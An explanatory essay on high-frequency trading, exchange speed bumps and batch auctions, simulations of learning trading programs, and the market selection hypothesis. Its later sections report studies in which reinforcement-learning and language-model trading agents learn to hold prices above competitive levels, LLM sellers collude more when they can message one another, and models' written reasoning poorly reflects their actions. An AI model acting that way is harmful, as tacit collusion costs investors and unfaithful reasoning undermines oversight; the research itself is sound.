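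Eurex has since extended the delay to other options. Optiver, a market maker that benefits from the delay, supports it and credits it with increasing competition and improving liquidity. Even so, Optiver warned that Eurex's planned delay of 1.5 milliseconds for options on the German DAX index could disadvantage traders who take quotes, according to The TRADE's *Eurex’s incoming options speed bump could disadvantage liquidity takers, HFT firm warns*.

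Eurex also announced the protection for currency products in April 2019 (Chender, 2019, *Eurex introduces speed bump on FX suite*). There seems to be no public measurement yet of how the delay affected spreads or fast traders in those products.

### Why exchanges keep the race

Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2024) that exchanges have little reason to end the speed race because they sell the fast data feeds and co-location that traders use to compete in it. American exchanges charge each side of a trade an average of only $0.0001 a share, but in 2015 they earned between $675 million and $790 million from these services.

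A share is the same wherever it trades, so investors can go to the cheapest exchange, and this competition pushes trading fees almost to zero. Exchanges face less competition when they sell fast access, because a firm that wants to win races on Nasdaq has to buy that access from Nasdaq.

In the model, a single exchange that switched to batch auctions would attract all the trading. Investors would no longer pay a wider spread because of sniping, and the exchange could keep part of the saving as a fee. Other exchanges would copy it. Once two or more offered batch auctions, competition would drive the fee to zero, and none of them could charge traders for speed.

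Suppose an exchange earns $100 million a year from selling speed, and could earn $600 million a year as the only batch exchange. If it discounts future income at 10 percent a year, the speed income is worth about $1 billion today. One year as the only batch exchange is worth about $545 million, so the exchange should keep continuous trading. Two years are worth about $1.04 billion, just enough to make it switch. Budish and colleagues propose that regulators forbid copying for a limited time, and roughly estimate that one or two years might be enough.

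In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had little income from selling speed to lose, proposed an asymmetric delay. It was the only proposal that would have dealt fully with latency arbitrage, and larger exchanges opposed it. The New York Stock Exchange's parent group then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. This fits the theory well, though it is only one case.

The theory does not explain Taiwan, where the exchange had almost no competitors to copy it. Indriawan and colleagues suggest a simpler motive that may also apply elsewhere. Exchanges earn fees on trading volume, and every successful snipe adds to that volume.

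The trading firms have even more to lose than the exchanges. In the model, with at least three exchange companies and six fast firms, the exchanges collect less than 30 percent of the profits from sniping, and the firms keep the rest.

### Batch auctions among many exchanges

The prediction that a batch exchange would attract all the trading assumes that investors can easily trade across several exchanges. But an investor buying at several exchanges at once cannot know whether an order in a batch auction will execute until the auction ends. Citadel Securities raises this objection and another about how to divide shares when too many traders bid the same price. If each receives a proportion of what it asked for, a trader who wants 500 shares has a reason to ask for 1,000.

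Separate auctions could also start a new race. If one exchange's auction closes a millisecond before another's, traders can compete to be the first to use its result in the later auction. Closing all the auctions at the same moment would prevent this, but rival exchanges would have to coordinate their clocks.

A rule change at one exchange may also move the problem to another. Le Moign describes a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay improves liquidity on one exchange but sends informed traders to another, where spreads widen, and investors as a whole are worse off. Consistent with this model, fast traders moved from Eurex to Euronext, but spreads on Euronext narrowed instead of widening.

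### The rules in 2026

Regulators have mostly left the ranking of orders to the exchanges. Lin describes European requirements for testing and risk controls and a Japanese register of high-frequency traders, but these do not change who wins a race. In the United States, the SEC decided in 2016 that Rule 611 would protect quotes with a delay of up to 1 millisecond. That limit accommodated IEX but not auctions held every 100 milliseconds. In 2021 the SEC allowed the exchange company Cboe to add periodic auctions to the continuous trading at its small BYX exchange.

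On 11 June 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the rule had "unintended consequences" that had held back the markets, according to Mondo Visione's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Regulation NMS Rules 611 And 610(e)* (2026). The public comment period ended on 17 August.

Abolishing the order protection rule would have mixed effects on attempts to slow trading. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) says abolition could affect trading venues' incentives but leaves much open. An exchange could adopt longer delays or batch auctions without losing protection for its quotes, because no quotes would be protected. But a new exchange would lack the guarantee that helped IEX. Budish and colleagues rely partly on that guarantee when they predict that a batch exchange would win business, so abolishing the rule could make it easier to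 open such an exchange but harder to attract orders to it.

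## Learning programs that keep prices uncompetitive in simulation

Batch auctions protect stale quotes only if rival buyers bid against one another. Economists have used simulations to test whether trading programs that learn from their own profits keep competing or start holding back without being told to. Programs that hold back because they watch and punish their rivals have acquired some strategic depth on their own. But programs can also reach the same high profits by all making the same mistake.

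### A market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market that trades a new asset in every period, much like an option about to expire. It has four kinds of participant:

- Informed traders, usually two, know exactly what the asset will pay. These are the learning programs.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
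- Contrarian investors ignore news. They buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and noise orders, but not who sent them, and sets the price. It tries to avoid both large holdings and prices far from the asset's value.

An informed trader's orders move the price against it. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its average price, each unit bought raises the price by $1, and each of two informed traders can buy 3 or 4 units. If both buy 4, the price rises by $8 and each trader makes $4 per unit, or $16 in total. The table shows one trader's profit in each case.

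| | Rival buys 3 | Rival buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys 3 | $18 | $15 |
| Trader buys 4 | $20 | $16 |

Each trader does better buying 4 whatever its rival does, so competing traders both buy 4. This is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing only its own order. A monopolist controlling both would have each buy 3.

Dou and colleagues place the traders' profits between these two levels with the index

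Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit, π_N the profit under competition and π_M the profit each would earn if they acted as a monopoly. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. An average profit of $17.50 gives an index of 0.75, although it is only about 9 percent more than the competitive $16. With two traders, a high index can describe a fairly small gain.

### How the programs learn

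The informed traders use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every combination of a situation and an order. After each period it revises one entry:

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) Q(s, x) + α [π + ρ max Q(s′, x′)].

Here *s* is the situation (the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value), *x* is the order the program placed, and π is the profit on that order. The "max" term is the highest entry for the next situation, *s′*, over all possible orders *x′*, and serves as the program's estimate of its future profit from then on. The discount factor ρ, 0.95 in the main experiments, is the weight on future profits. The forgetting rate α, 0.01, is the weight on the newest result relative to what the program had already learned.

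The program usually places the order with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random to try it out. The chance of a random order gradually falls to zero. With 31 price levels, 10 possible asset values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. The program has no information that rivals exist. Once training ends, it only has to look up an order in the table, so it could be as fast and simple as any program in the latency race.

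### Learning to punish

In a market with very little noise and many contrarian investors, the programs' index averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs. They earned profits about 10 percent above the competitive level, at the contrarian investors' expense.

To find out what sustained these profits, Dou and colleagues forced one trained program to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more than usual, at the other program's expense. In the next period both programs traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual. The researchers also moved the price with unexpected noise orders. The programs did not react to a tiny move, but three larger moves of very different sizes each set off about the same burst of aggressive trading, which faded after two periods. When they removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the index fell to zero.

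Dou and colleagues explain how the programs learn this behaviour:

1. While all the programs are ordering at random, large orders earn the most, so their estimated values rise.
2. As random orders become rarer, every program places large orders. Prices move strongly, profits disappoint, and the estimates for large orders fall.
3. Occasional experiments show that small orders do better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. When all the programs place small orders, the price keeps moving moderately, so the same situation returns and the estimates for small orders rise further.
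4. After a strong price move, a large order is still the best choice, because the others will place large orders too. One program's large order therefore provokes large orders from all of them.

The program shows strategic depth in the plain sense, because it gives up profit now to keep profits higher later, and its restraint depends on how its rivals have traded. The index also rose when the researchers gave future profits more weight. But the program looks back only one period, and it recognises a pattern in prices without reasoning about a rival's aims. It cannot tell a rival's large order from a noise trader's, so it punishes both.

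The programs also need extremely little noise trading to learn to punish. By the model's formulas, an informed trader's typical order is about 100 units, while the typical noise order in this experiment was 0.1 units. Punishment remained the main explanation for high profits only up to noise of about 2.7 units. Above that level, the programs could not infer well enough from the last price what their rivals had done. With few contrarian investors, the programs did not learn to punish at any level of noise. In that case, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so informed traders have to keep their orders small, and noise dominates the price.

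### Sharing a bias

Dou and colleagues then raised the typical noise order to 100 units, about the size of an informed order. The programs earned almost the same profits as in the quiet market, but about a fifth now came from noise traders. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively, it made an extra profit and the other did not react. The first program went back to its smaller order anyway. Giving more weight to future profits made little difference.

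The programs had wrongly learned that large orders were bad. In the example above, suppose noise traders buy or sell 10 units with equal probability, moving the price up or down by $10. Both informed traders buy 4 units. If the noise traders sell, each informed trader gains 4 × (12 − 8 + 10) = $56. If the noise traders buy, each informed trader loses 4 × (10 + 8 − 12) = $24. Each informed trader's average gain is still $16.

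To keep the arithmetic short, let the programs ignore the future (ρ = 0) and use a forgetting rate of 0.9, far higher than in the study. They start with correct estimates for a market where the rival buys 4 units, which are 16 for buying 4 and 15 for buying 3. Then the noise traders buy, and the estimate for buying 4 becomes

0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × (−24) = −20.

Both programs have the same bad luck and switch to 3 units. A program that buys 3 can't lose more than $15 in a period, even if its rival buys 4, so its estimate for 3 units cannot fall to −20. Neither program will buy 4 again unless one tries a random order. Each now earns $18 on average instead of $16.

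Good luck at the start would have raised the estimate for buying 4 to 52, which is also wrong, but the programs would have kept buying 4 and revising the estimate until they had bad luck. They correct estimates that are too high but not ones that are too low, because they stop using an order when its estimate is low. This affects large orders more because noise in the price costs more on 4 units than on 3. If the noise moved the price by only 50 cents, the worst result of buying 4 against a rival that buys 4 would be $14, better than the worst result of buying 3 ($13.50), and the programs would no longer get stuck on the smaller order.

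Either program could raise its average profit from $18 to $20 by buying 4 again, and its rival would not respond, so no strategy sustains these profits. Managers could make a similar mistake with whole trading programs. If they switch off a profitable but erratic program after a bad month, they never see the results that would have changed their minds. Firms that do this will favour steady programs over better ones.

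### Market makers that learn

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, gave Q-learning to the market makers instead. Their programs learned to protect themselves against better-informed customers, but also charged a markup over the competitive price. The markup was larger when the programs received noisier feedback about what a price earned on average. It was also larger when no customer had better information, even though market makers are safest then. An earlier version of the paper reports that the markup shrank as more market makers competed.

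As Dou and colleagues point out, these programs keep no record of past prices, so they cannot punish a rival for undercutting them. Their markup is therefore more like one produced by the shared bias than one sustained by the threat of punishment.

Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. They compared the resulting spreads with those under Nash equilibrium and under full collusion, where no dealer can earn more without another earning less. Their programs could settle on spreads above the competitive level even though the dealers shared no information about prices, so prices can evidently stay uncompetitive without a crude table of estimates.

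The programs' goals and the exchange's rules also affect how competitive prices are. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a program whose goal was to reduce its opponent's profit took much of the order flow and narrowed the average spread. *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (2022) found that a large tick obstructs competition among learning market makers. A smaller tick made trading cheaper but slowed their learning. The paper also notes that human dealers on Nasdaq used to avoid quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Many took this as evidence of tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement, and its discovery helped bring about the switch to prices in cents.

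### Testing for punishment, and language models

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly whether programs punish one another, which high profits cannot show. They copy a running simulation, force one program in the copy to deviate for a period, and compare its rival's behaviour in the two versions.

In Tran and Yu's trading market, Q-learners moved 86 percent of the way from competitive order sizes to those of a cartel. When one program deviated, its rivals never reacted, and it gained 23 percent of a period's competitive profit. Programs that ignored the future restricted their orders even more, so the threat of punishment cannot have been the reason. The bias in their learning disappeared when the programs also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. With very little noise, rivals did react, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. These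 results don't refute Dou and colleagues. Both studies find that shared bias is the main cause of high profits in a market without contrarian investors, such as Tran and Yu's.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning. Two copies of one model learned to order exactly as many units as the asset was worth. In one setting, these orders happened to earn them about 15 percent more than competition would have, roughly what a cartel would earn. The model placed the same orders when it traded alone, so the two copies were not coordinating.

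In a separate game where firms set prices, models learned different strategies depending on the rival they trained against. When the rival copied the model's last price, the model learned to keep its price high but never learned to punish price cuts. A model trained against a rival that kept undercutting it learned to match the cuts. Pairs of either kind of model could earn about 50 percent more than competing firms. Only pairs trained against the undercutting rival made a price cut unprofitable, and they did so in four of nine training runs. None of these models learned to start the price war that would have stopped the undercutting, because they almost never tried one.

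Language models given only written instructions did not punish in the trading market unless Tran and Yu told them to. GPT-5.5 with reasoning traded at close to the competitive level. In the pricing game, many models wrote about price wars that they never started, so their notes were a poor guide to their behaviour. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, similarly concludes that reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

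Language models, unlike Q-learners, can also discuss prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another. Pressure to make more profit led them to collude sooner and more strongly. Mixing different models did not always reduce collusion, though sellers run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more than those run by GPT-4.1. Anonymous stock exchanges don't let traders message one another, so these results apply more directly to markets where traders negotiate.

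### Would it happen in a real market?

The Q-learners learn slowly, needing between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. Dou and colleagues counted a run as settled only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. If each period were the last day of an option's life, with one expiry every trading day, 20 million periods would take about 79,000 years. If each period lasted a millisecond, 20 million would fit into a single trading day and 50 billion would take more than eight years, but the programs would need to learn a new asset's true value every millisecond.

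Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them, and that their own experiments took at most six hours on 400 processor cores. Training in advance solves the problem of time, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes research in which collusion between pricing programs broke down when they moved from the training environment to the market. A trading firm also has to train against imitations of its rivals without knowing what their programs have learned.

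The same paper finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in setting prices. Q-learning is slow partly because it estimates every table entry separately. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points to algorithms that use the relations between neighbouring prices, which Q-learning ignores. Simulations of more advanced learners have given mixed results. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites some in which neural networks colluded much as Q-learners do, while Tran and Yu cite others in which such programs priced closer to the competitive level.

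Another objection is that the simulated traders use identical algorithms. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues write that identical algorithms help both kinds of collusion but are not necessary for it. They expect real firms' algorithms to become alike because many firms build on similar models. They also argue that no firm would gain by adopting a better algorithm, since its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would disappear.

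That last argument is weak, because the same reasoning would have kept trading firms out of the latency race, which they joined. In the example above, a firm whose researchers noticed the bias could buy 4 units and make $20 a period while its rival's profit fell to $15. Competition between firms' research should therefore tend to remove a shared bias, provided that some firm looks for it. Uncompetitive prices sustained by punishment would be harder to undo, because a firm that traded more aggressively would lose its advantage as soon as the others responded.

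The simulations also have few traders and no new entrants. Dou and colleagues simulated two to nine informed traders, and the index fell as the number grew, although in the quiet market it began to fall only from four traders upward. Small numbers are plausible for the fastest trading, since six firms won more than 80 percent of the races in London. But a market with unusually high profits should attract new firms, and a newcomer may not have learned to hold back.

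Direct evidence from live financial markets is missing, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that few studies observe trading agents together in these markets. The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where margins rose gradually over a couple of years after pricing software became common. Petrol stations post their prices publicly, so a station can see a rival's price cut much more easily than a trader on an anonymous exchange can identify a rival's order.

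Wide spreads on a real exchange would not prove collusion either. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (2026) shows that volatility alone can widen spreads in a way that could look like collusion in a test based on prices. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) similarly points out that high profits can have causes other than coordination.

### What regulators can do about it

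The SEC has warned that trading algorithms might learn to coordinate without an agreement. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. Their paper cites no measurements to support his claim.

Enforcers of competition law mainly look for communication or shared intent, and neither exists in these simulations. For that reason, Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating. This definition includes shared mistakes, so it covers cases that call for different remedies.

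A regulator could try to prevent punishment by limiting how much trading programs remember. Dou and colleagues warn that such limits could strengthen the shared bias, because simpler programs are worse at correcting their mistakes. Tran and Yu's test could distinguish punishment from shared bias, but it requires forcing a deviation in a copy of the market. For programs already in use, the regulator would have to run them in such a copy, or accept less precise results from comparing how rivals respond to deviations across similar real markets.

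## What the theory of market selection says survives

In the simulations, a firm that noticed its rivals' shared bias could have traded against it and taken some of their profits. Economists have long used a general version of this idea, the market selection hypothesis, according to which competition moves money from people who decide badly to people who decide well, until the market behaves as if everyone in it were rational. Applying the hypothesis to trading programs requires knowing what "deciding well" means, which economists took about half a century to work out.

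### Survival without good reasons

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever reasoning led to it. The firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit. Alchian compared this to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". The comparison is literally true of the latency race, in which a firm's income depended on its speed rank. London School of Economics' *What have we learnt about financial ecology, market speed & auctions?* (2023) similarly argues that relative speed is worth even more to a firm than people appreciate, while further increases in absolute speed no longer improve markets.

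Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving, although no traveller chose wisely. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no one changes route.

Something like this happened among the fast traders in Chicago. Baron and colleagues found that aggressive firms, those that started most of their own trades, accounted for 15 percent of trading in S&P 500 futures in August 2010 and 23 percent two years later. Firms with a mixed style lost market share. The market became more aggressive even though no firm that began with a mixed or passive style became an aggressive one.

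The economist Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that businesses acting as if they maximised their returns will prosper and expand while others lose resources. He concluded that economists can safely assume that businesses maximise. His argument holds only if some firm is already maximising, because competition can't select behaviour that nobody has tried. Profits also have to make a firm bigger, either because it reinvests them or because they attract investors. And the most profitable behaviour has to remain the most profitable as more firms adopt it, which was not true of the Santa Fe winner's waiting strategy.

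*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes Dutta and Radner's result that a firm can fail even if it maximises the expected value of its dividends. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount of money in the business, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Jane Street could absorb a $15 billion loss in one month partly because its owners had left so much money in the firm. Paying out more might have benefited the owners while making the firm less likely to survive.

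Alchian also warned against treating long survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Luck is a poor explanation for the success of the fast firms in Chicago, however, because a firm's profits on one day predicted its profits the next day and even months later.

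### Patience and accuracy

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a precise version of the hypothesis for complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event separately. Two things decide who survives. One is the trader's discount factor β, the weight given to consumption in the next period relative to this one. The other is how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If event *s* has a true probability of ρ(*s*) and the trader believes it is *b*(*s*), the survival index is

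log β − Σ ρ(*s*) log[ρ(*s*)/*b*(*s*)].

The sum over all possible events is called relative entropy. It is zero when beliefs are exact and positive otherwise. In an economy of limited size, every trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses their whole share of consumption.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain the result with a simple case. Each trader saves a fraction β of their wealth every period and divides the savings among bets in proportion to their beliefs. Traders who bet on the event that happens share the whole pool. The logarithm of one trader's wealth relative to another's changes each period, on average, by the difference between their indexes.

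Suppose Ann has exact beliefs and Ben does not, but Ben is more patient.

| | Discount factor | Log of discount factor | Error of beliefs | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Ben | 0.97 | −0.030 | 0.01 | −0.040 |

An error of 0.01 is quite large. Ben would make it if he thought an event had a 57 percent chance when the true chance was 50 percent. He still gains on Ann by about 1.1 percent a period, which doubles his wealth relative to hers every 64 periods. In the end he owns nearly everything, and the market permanently puts the event's chance at 57 percent, even though a perfectly informed trader was there from the start.

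In a trading firm, the discount factor corresponds roughly to how much of their money the owners leave in the business. Renaissance paid out Medallion's profits, while Jane Street kept more of its profits and grew much larger. Both histories fit the index, but they illustrate its patience term and are poor evidence of which firm predicts better.

Patience in this sense doesn't require planning. Ben can use the same rule for saving and betting in every period without looking ahead. The index also doesn't depend on how a trader forms beliefs, so a short table of numbers and a network with billions of weights have the same index if they produce the same forecasts. The model can't explain the London races because everyone in it trades at the same moment and takes prices as given, so nobody gains by arriving first or by anticipating a rival's next move.

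The model also assumes that computation is free. If Ben had to pay for research out of his wealth, eliminating his error of 0.01 would help him survive only if the research cost less than about 1 percent of his wealth each period. A firm with enormous capital can pay for an expensive model much more easily than a small firm can, provided it can put all that capital to use.

Selection can favour simple models even when computing power is not a constraint. Blume and Easley compare traders who start out uncertain and learn from data. If the truth lies within the range of models each trader considers, the trader with the fewest parameters to estimate learns fastest and drives out the others. If a trader has two fewer parameters to estimate than a rival, the ratio of its wealth to the rival's grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations. But a trader whose simple model leaves out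 something important never eliminates the error, and loses to any equally patient rival that can learn the truth. Cho's preference for linear regression when data are scarce is consistent with these results. So is the move to neural networks at XTX and Hudson River Trading, if their earlier models had left out patterns that a larger one could find.

The market can also adapt while every trader's beliefs stay fixed. Suppose two traders with equal wealth and equal patience put the chance of an event at 60 and 40 percent. The price reflects the average, 50 percent. If the event happens, the first trader ends up with 60 percent of the wealth, and the price now reflects a chance of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40, or 52 percent. A statistician who had started with equal confidence in the two beliefs would also revise the estimate to 52 percent. Prices in a market of programs that never learn can therefore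 adjust to new evidence as a statistician's estimates would, as long as money keeps moving between the programs.

### The Kelly rule

A trader who saves at the highest rate in the market and bets in proportion to the true probabilities is following a version of the Kelly rule. J. L. Kelly published the rule in 1956 for gamblers who want their money to grow as fast as possible over many bets. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which can be very different from maximising expected profit.

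Suppose a program predicts correctly 55 percent of the time, and each bet either doubles the stake or loses it. The Kelly rule is to stake 10 percent of current wealth each time. The expected gain is then 1 percent of wealth per bet, and after 1,000 bets a typical player has about 150 times the starting amount. Someone who stakes 30 percent has an expected gain per bet three times as large, but typically ends with less than a ten-millionth of the starting amount. A few extraordinarily lucky players account for the high average.

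High expected returns therefore do not ensure survival. In the early 1990s, DeLong and colleagues argued that overconfident traders might survive as a group because the extra risk they took earned them a higher average return. Blume and Easley reply that with any fixed number of traders, each overconfident trader's share of wealth eventually shrinks to nothing, so the group's share does too.

Under the Kelly rule, a firm should bet less when a strategy's expected return falls and its risk stays the same. Trading firms have often done the opposite. The quantitative funds that lost heavily in August 2007, for example, had borrowed more as their returns fell. Fast market makers generally limit each position to a small part of their capital, which is consistent with the rule, but following it exactly requires much more than a position limit.

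### When knowledge gives no way to bet

In incomplete markets, a trader may know that someone else is wrong and have no way to profit from it. Blume and Easley construct a case with a single asset and two equally patient traders. One correctly believes that each dollar invested will return $2, and the other wrongly expects $3. The optimist saves more because the asset looks more attractive, and the informed trader can't bet against that belief because no one offers such a bet. The informed trader starts with half of their combined wealth and has about 2.5 percent of it nine periods later.

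If an additional asset let the traders bet on the return, the optimist would disappear instead. Coury and Sciubba show more generally that some wrong beliefs can survive in incomplete markets, whatever the traders' discount factors are.

Blume and Easley (2010) note in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* that the hypothesis can fail even in complete markets if consumption in the economy grows too quickly or if patience and beliefs are correlated, as they are for Ann and Ben. According to *Market selection in large economies* (2019), traders' attitudes to risk can affect survival when each trader is a tiny part of a very large market.

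Jane Street's stakes in private companies did not trade in anything close to a complete market. Someone who thought an AI company was overvalued had no order book in which to short its shares, so optimists could keep large paper gains for years without losing money to skilled opponents. Traders can usually bet against a large listed share within seconds, so accurate beliefs should matter more in the market for those shares.

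### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

The survival results concern the very long run. How quickly selection works depends on how noisy profits are.

Suppose a program's yearly returns above the riskless rate average μ and have a standard deviation of σ. If returns are independent over time, the total after *t* years averages μ*t* and typically varies by σ√*t*. Dividing the first by the second gives *S*√*t*, where *S* is the Sharpe ratio. A worthless program has a 5 percent chance of reaching 1.645 on this scale by luck. A good program's expected result reaches that threshold when

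*t* = (1.645/*S*)² years.

The 4/*S*² rule used for the earlier cases is the same calculation with a stricter threshold of two standard deviations. With either threshold, a good program has only an even chance of passing by that time, because half of the possible results are below average. For a 95 percent chance of passing, it needs four times as long. The table gives both times in calendar days, months or years.

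| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Even chance that a good program passes | 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 years | 43 years |
| 1 | 2.7 years | 10.8 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| 4.5 (the Chicago median) | 49 days | 195 days |
| 11 (the best Swedish firms) | 8 days | 33 days |

A firm can therefore tell within months which of its fast programs are good, but it may never get enough evidence to judge its slow ones. Impatient managers make the difference worse. A good program with a ratio of 0.5 still loses money in about 31 percent of years. If managers close every program that has a losing year, only 16 percent of these good programs will still be running after five years. A program with a ratio of 4.5 would almost never have a losing year. Regular reviews can therefore leave a firm with mostly fast programs, even if the slow ones would have made as much money over a lifetime.

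Testing many programs at once also raises the chance that a worthless one passes. If a firm tests 20 worthless programs, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist who has also worked in trading, calls this the "millionth monkey" problem in *Market force, ecology and evolution*. He estimates that markets take years or decades to become efficient, because investors take time to recognise a good strategy and its capital then takes time to grow. At 25 percent a year, a fund takes about ten years to grow tenfold.

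Small differences in skill are even harder to detect. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) gives the example of a strategy with a Sharpe ratio 0.1 above the roughly 0.5 from holding American shares. Confirming that improvement at two standard deviations would take about 400 years. By the same formula, telling a program with a ratio of 11 from one with a ratio of 10 would take four years. Firms can shorten the wait by running two versions in the same market at the same time, since much of the noise then affects both equally.

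The fast firms' record is consistent with this arithmetic, since the weakness of new entrants to the Chicago market was apparent within the two years that Baron and colleagues studied.

### Strategies as species

Farmer and others treat a market as an ecology, in which a trading strategy corresponds to a species and the money invested in it to the species' population. The survival index assigns each trader a fixed number, but in an ecology a strategy's success depends on how much money is invested in it and in its competitors.

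Scholl and colleagues simulated a market for one share with three strategies. Value investors buy when the price is low relative to dividends, trend followers buy when it has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell largely at random. Each strategy tends to do best when little money is invested in it. At one division of money among the strategies, all three earn about 2.05 percent a year, barely more than the 2 percent from holding the share.

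To measure crowding, Scholl and colleagues estimated how each strategy's return changes as money moves into it. Near the balanced mix, one more percentage point of the market's wealth in trend following cuts its yearly return by about 0.19 percentage points. The same increase cuts the return by 0.11 points for value investing and only 0.01 for noise trading. How the strategies affect one another also depends on the mix. Near balance, each strategy gains when another grows. Once value investors hold more than half of the wealth, more trend following lowers their returns, while more value investing raises trend followers' returns, as with predators and prey.

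The simulated market moves toward the balanced mix on average, but slowly and with large swings away from it. After 200 simulated years, the shares of wealth were often still more than 20 percent away from that mix. Making investors respond up to thirty times as strongly to past returns hardly changed the pace, but changing the amount of noise changed it substantially. These times apply to strategies with Sharpe ratios between about 0.3 and 0.5, so we can infer little from them about how long fast market making would take to settle down.

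*Market force, ecology and evolution* also gives a reason why crowding may shorten a strategy's horizon. Suppose a price will predictably rise by π, and an early purchase of size *c* raises it by *c*/λ, where λ measures how hard the price is to move. The buyer makes about

(π − *c*/λ)*c*,

which is greatest when *c* = λπ/2. Half of the predictable rise then remains. If four traders competed for it, each choosing the best order given the others' orders, only a fifth would remain. If a trader keeps adding money until the profit is gone, the rise doesn't disappear. It happens one step earlier, when the trader buys, and someone who foresees that purchase can profit by buying earlier still.

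Trend following works similarly in Farmer's model. A strategy based on the past 20 days creates price patterns that a 10-day strategy can exploit, but a 40-day strategy would lose money on them. So newcomers can enter only with shorter horizons. Foresight's *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, which Farmer and Spyros Skouras wrote for the British government in 2011, reports that algorithmic traders knew this kind of change well. As strategies became automated and spread, their horizons shortened, their performance fell and their users borrowed more. But Hudson River Trading has recently moved the other way, into positions lasting several days.

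Shorter horizons need not make trading simpler overall. Farmer expects that as traders remove the easy patterns, either individual strategies or the relations among them will become more complex. If modelling is expensive, traders will specialise, which could produce a market of narrow programs whose combined behaviour is very complicated. This idea fits the variety of fast trading firms, but Farmer offers it as a conjecture, and too little program code is public to test it.

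Showing who profits from whom requires data that identify both sides of each trade, which Baron and colleagues had. They measured profits over one-minute intervals on a futures contract worth about $50,000. Small traders lost an average of $3.49 a contract to the aggressive fast firms, medium-sized traders lost $2.49, and large institutions lost $1.92. The aggressive firms thus depended on slower traders for profits.

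Crowding is harder to find in the same data. The aggressive firms' share of trading rose by half over two years, but their average profits were, if anything, higher in August 2012 than in August 2010. The data cover only one market, and two years may be too short for crowding to appear. The latency race also differs from the ecological models, because its total prize doesn't shrink when more equally fast firms join.

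### Whether quick signals crowd out research

Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to do so. Prices therefore have to stay somewhat inaccurate for research to earn back its cost. In a model by Sciubba (2005) in which informed traders pay for their information, uninformed traders survive.

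Quick signals may make it harder to recover the cost of slow research. *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) models investors who can buy a rough signal now or a more precise one later. When the rough signal becomes cheaper, more investors trade on it, and prices move before the slower researchers have finished.

Suppose a share costs $100 and a news report suggests it is worth $102. There is an 80 percent chance that the report is right. Otherwise, the share is worth $100. A researcher can find out by tomorrow whether the report is right.

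1. If nobody trades on the report, the researcher can still buy at $100 tomorrow. The expected profit is 0.8 × $2, or $1.60 a share.
2. If fast traders react at once, they push the price to $101.60. The researcher now makes 40 cents by buying if the report is right, or $1.60 by selling short if it is wrong. The expected profit is 0.8 × $0.40 + 0.2 × $1.60, or 64 cents.

If the research costs $1 a share, it is worth doing in the first case but not the second. The price becomes more accurate today, but it stays at $101.60 tomorrow, when it could have reached its exact value.

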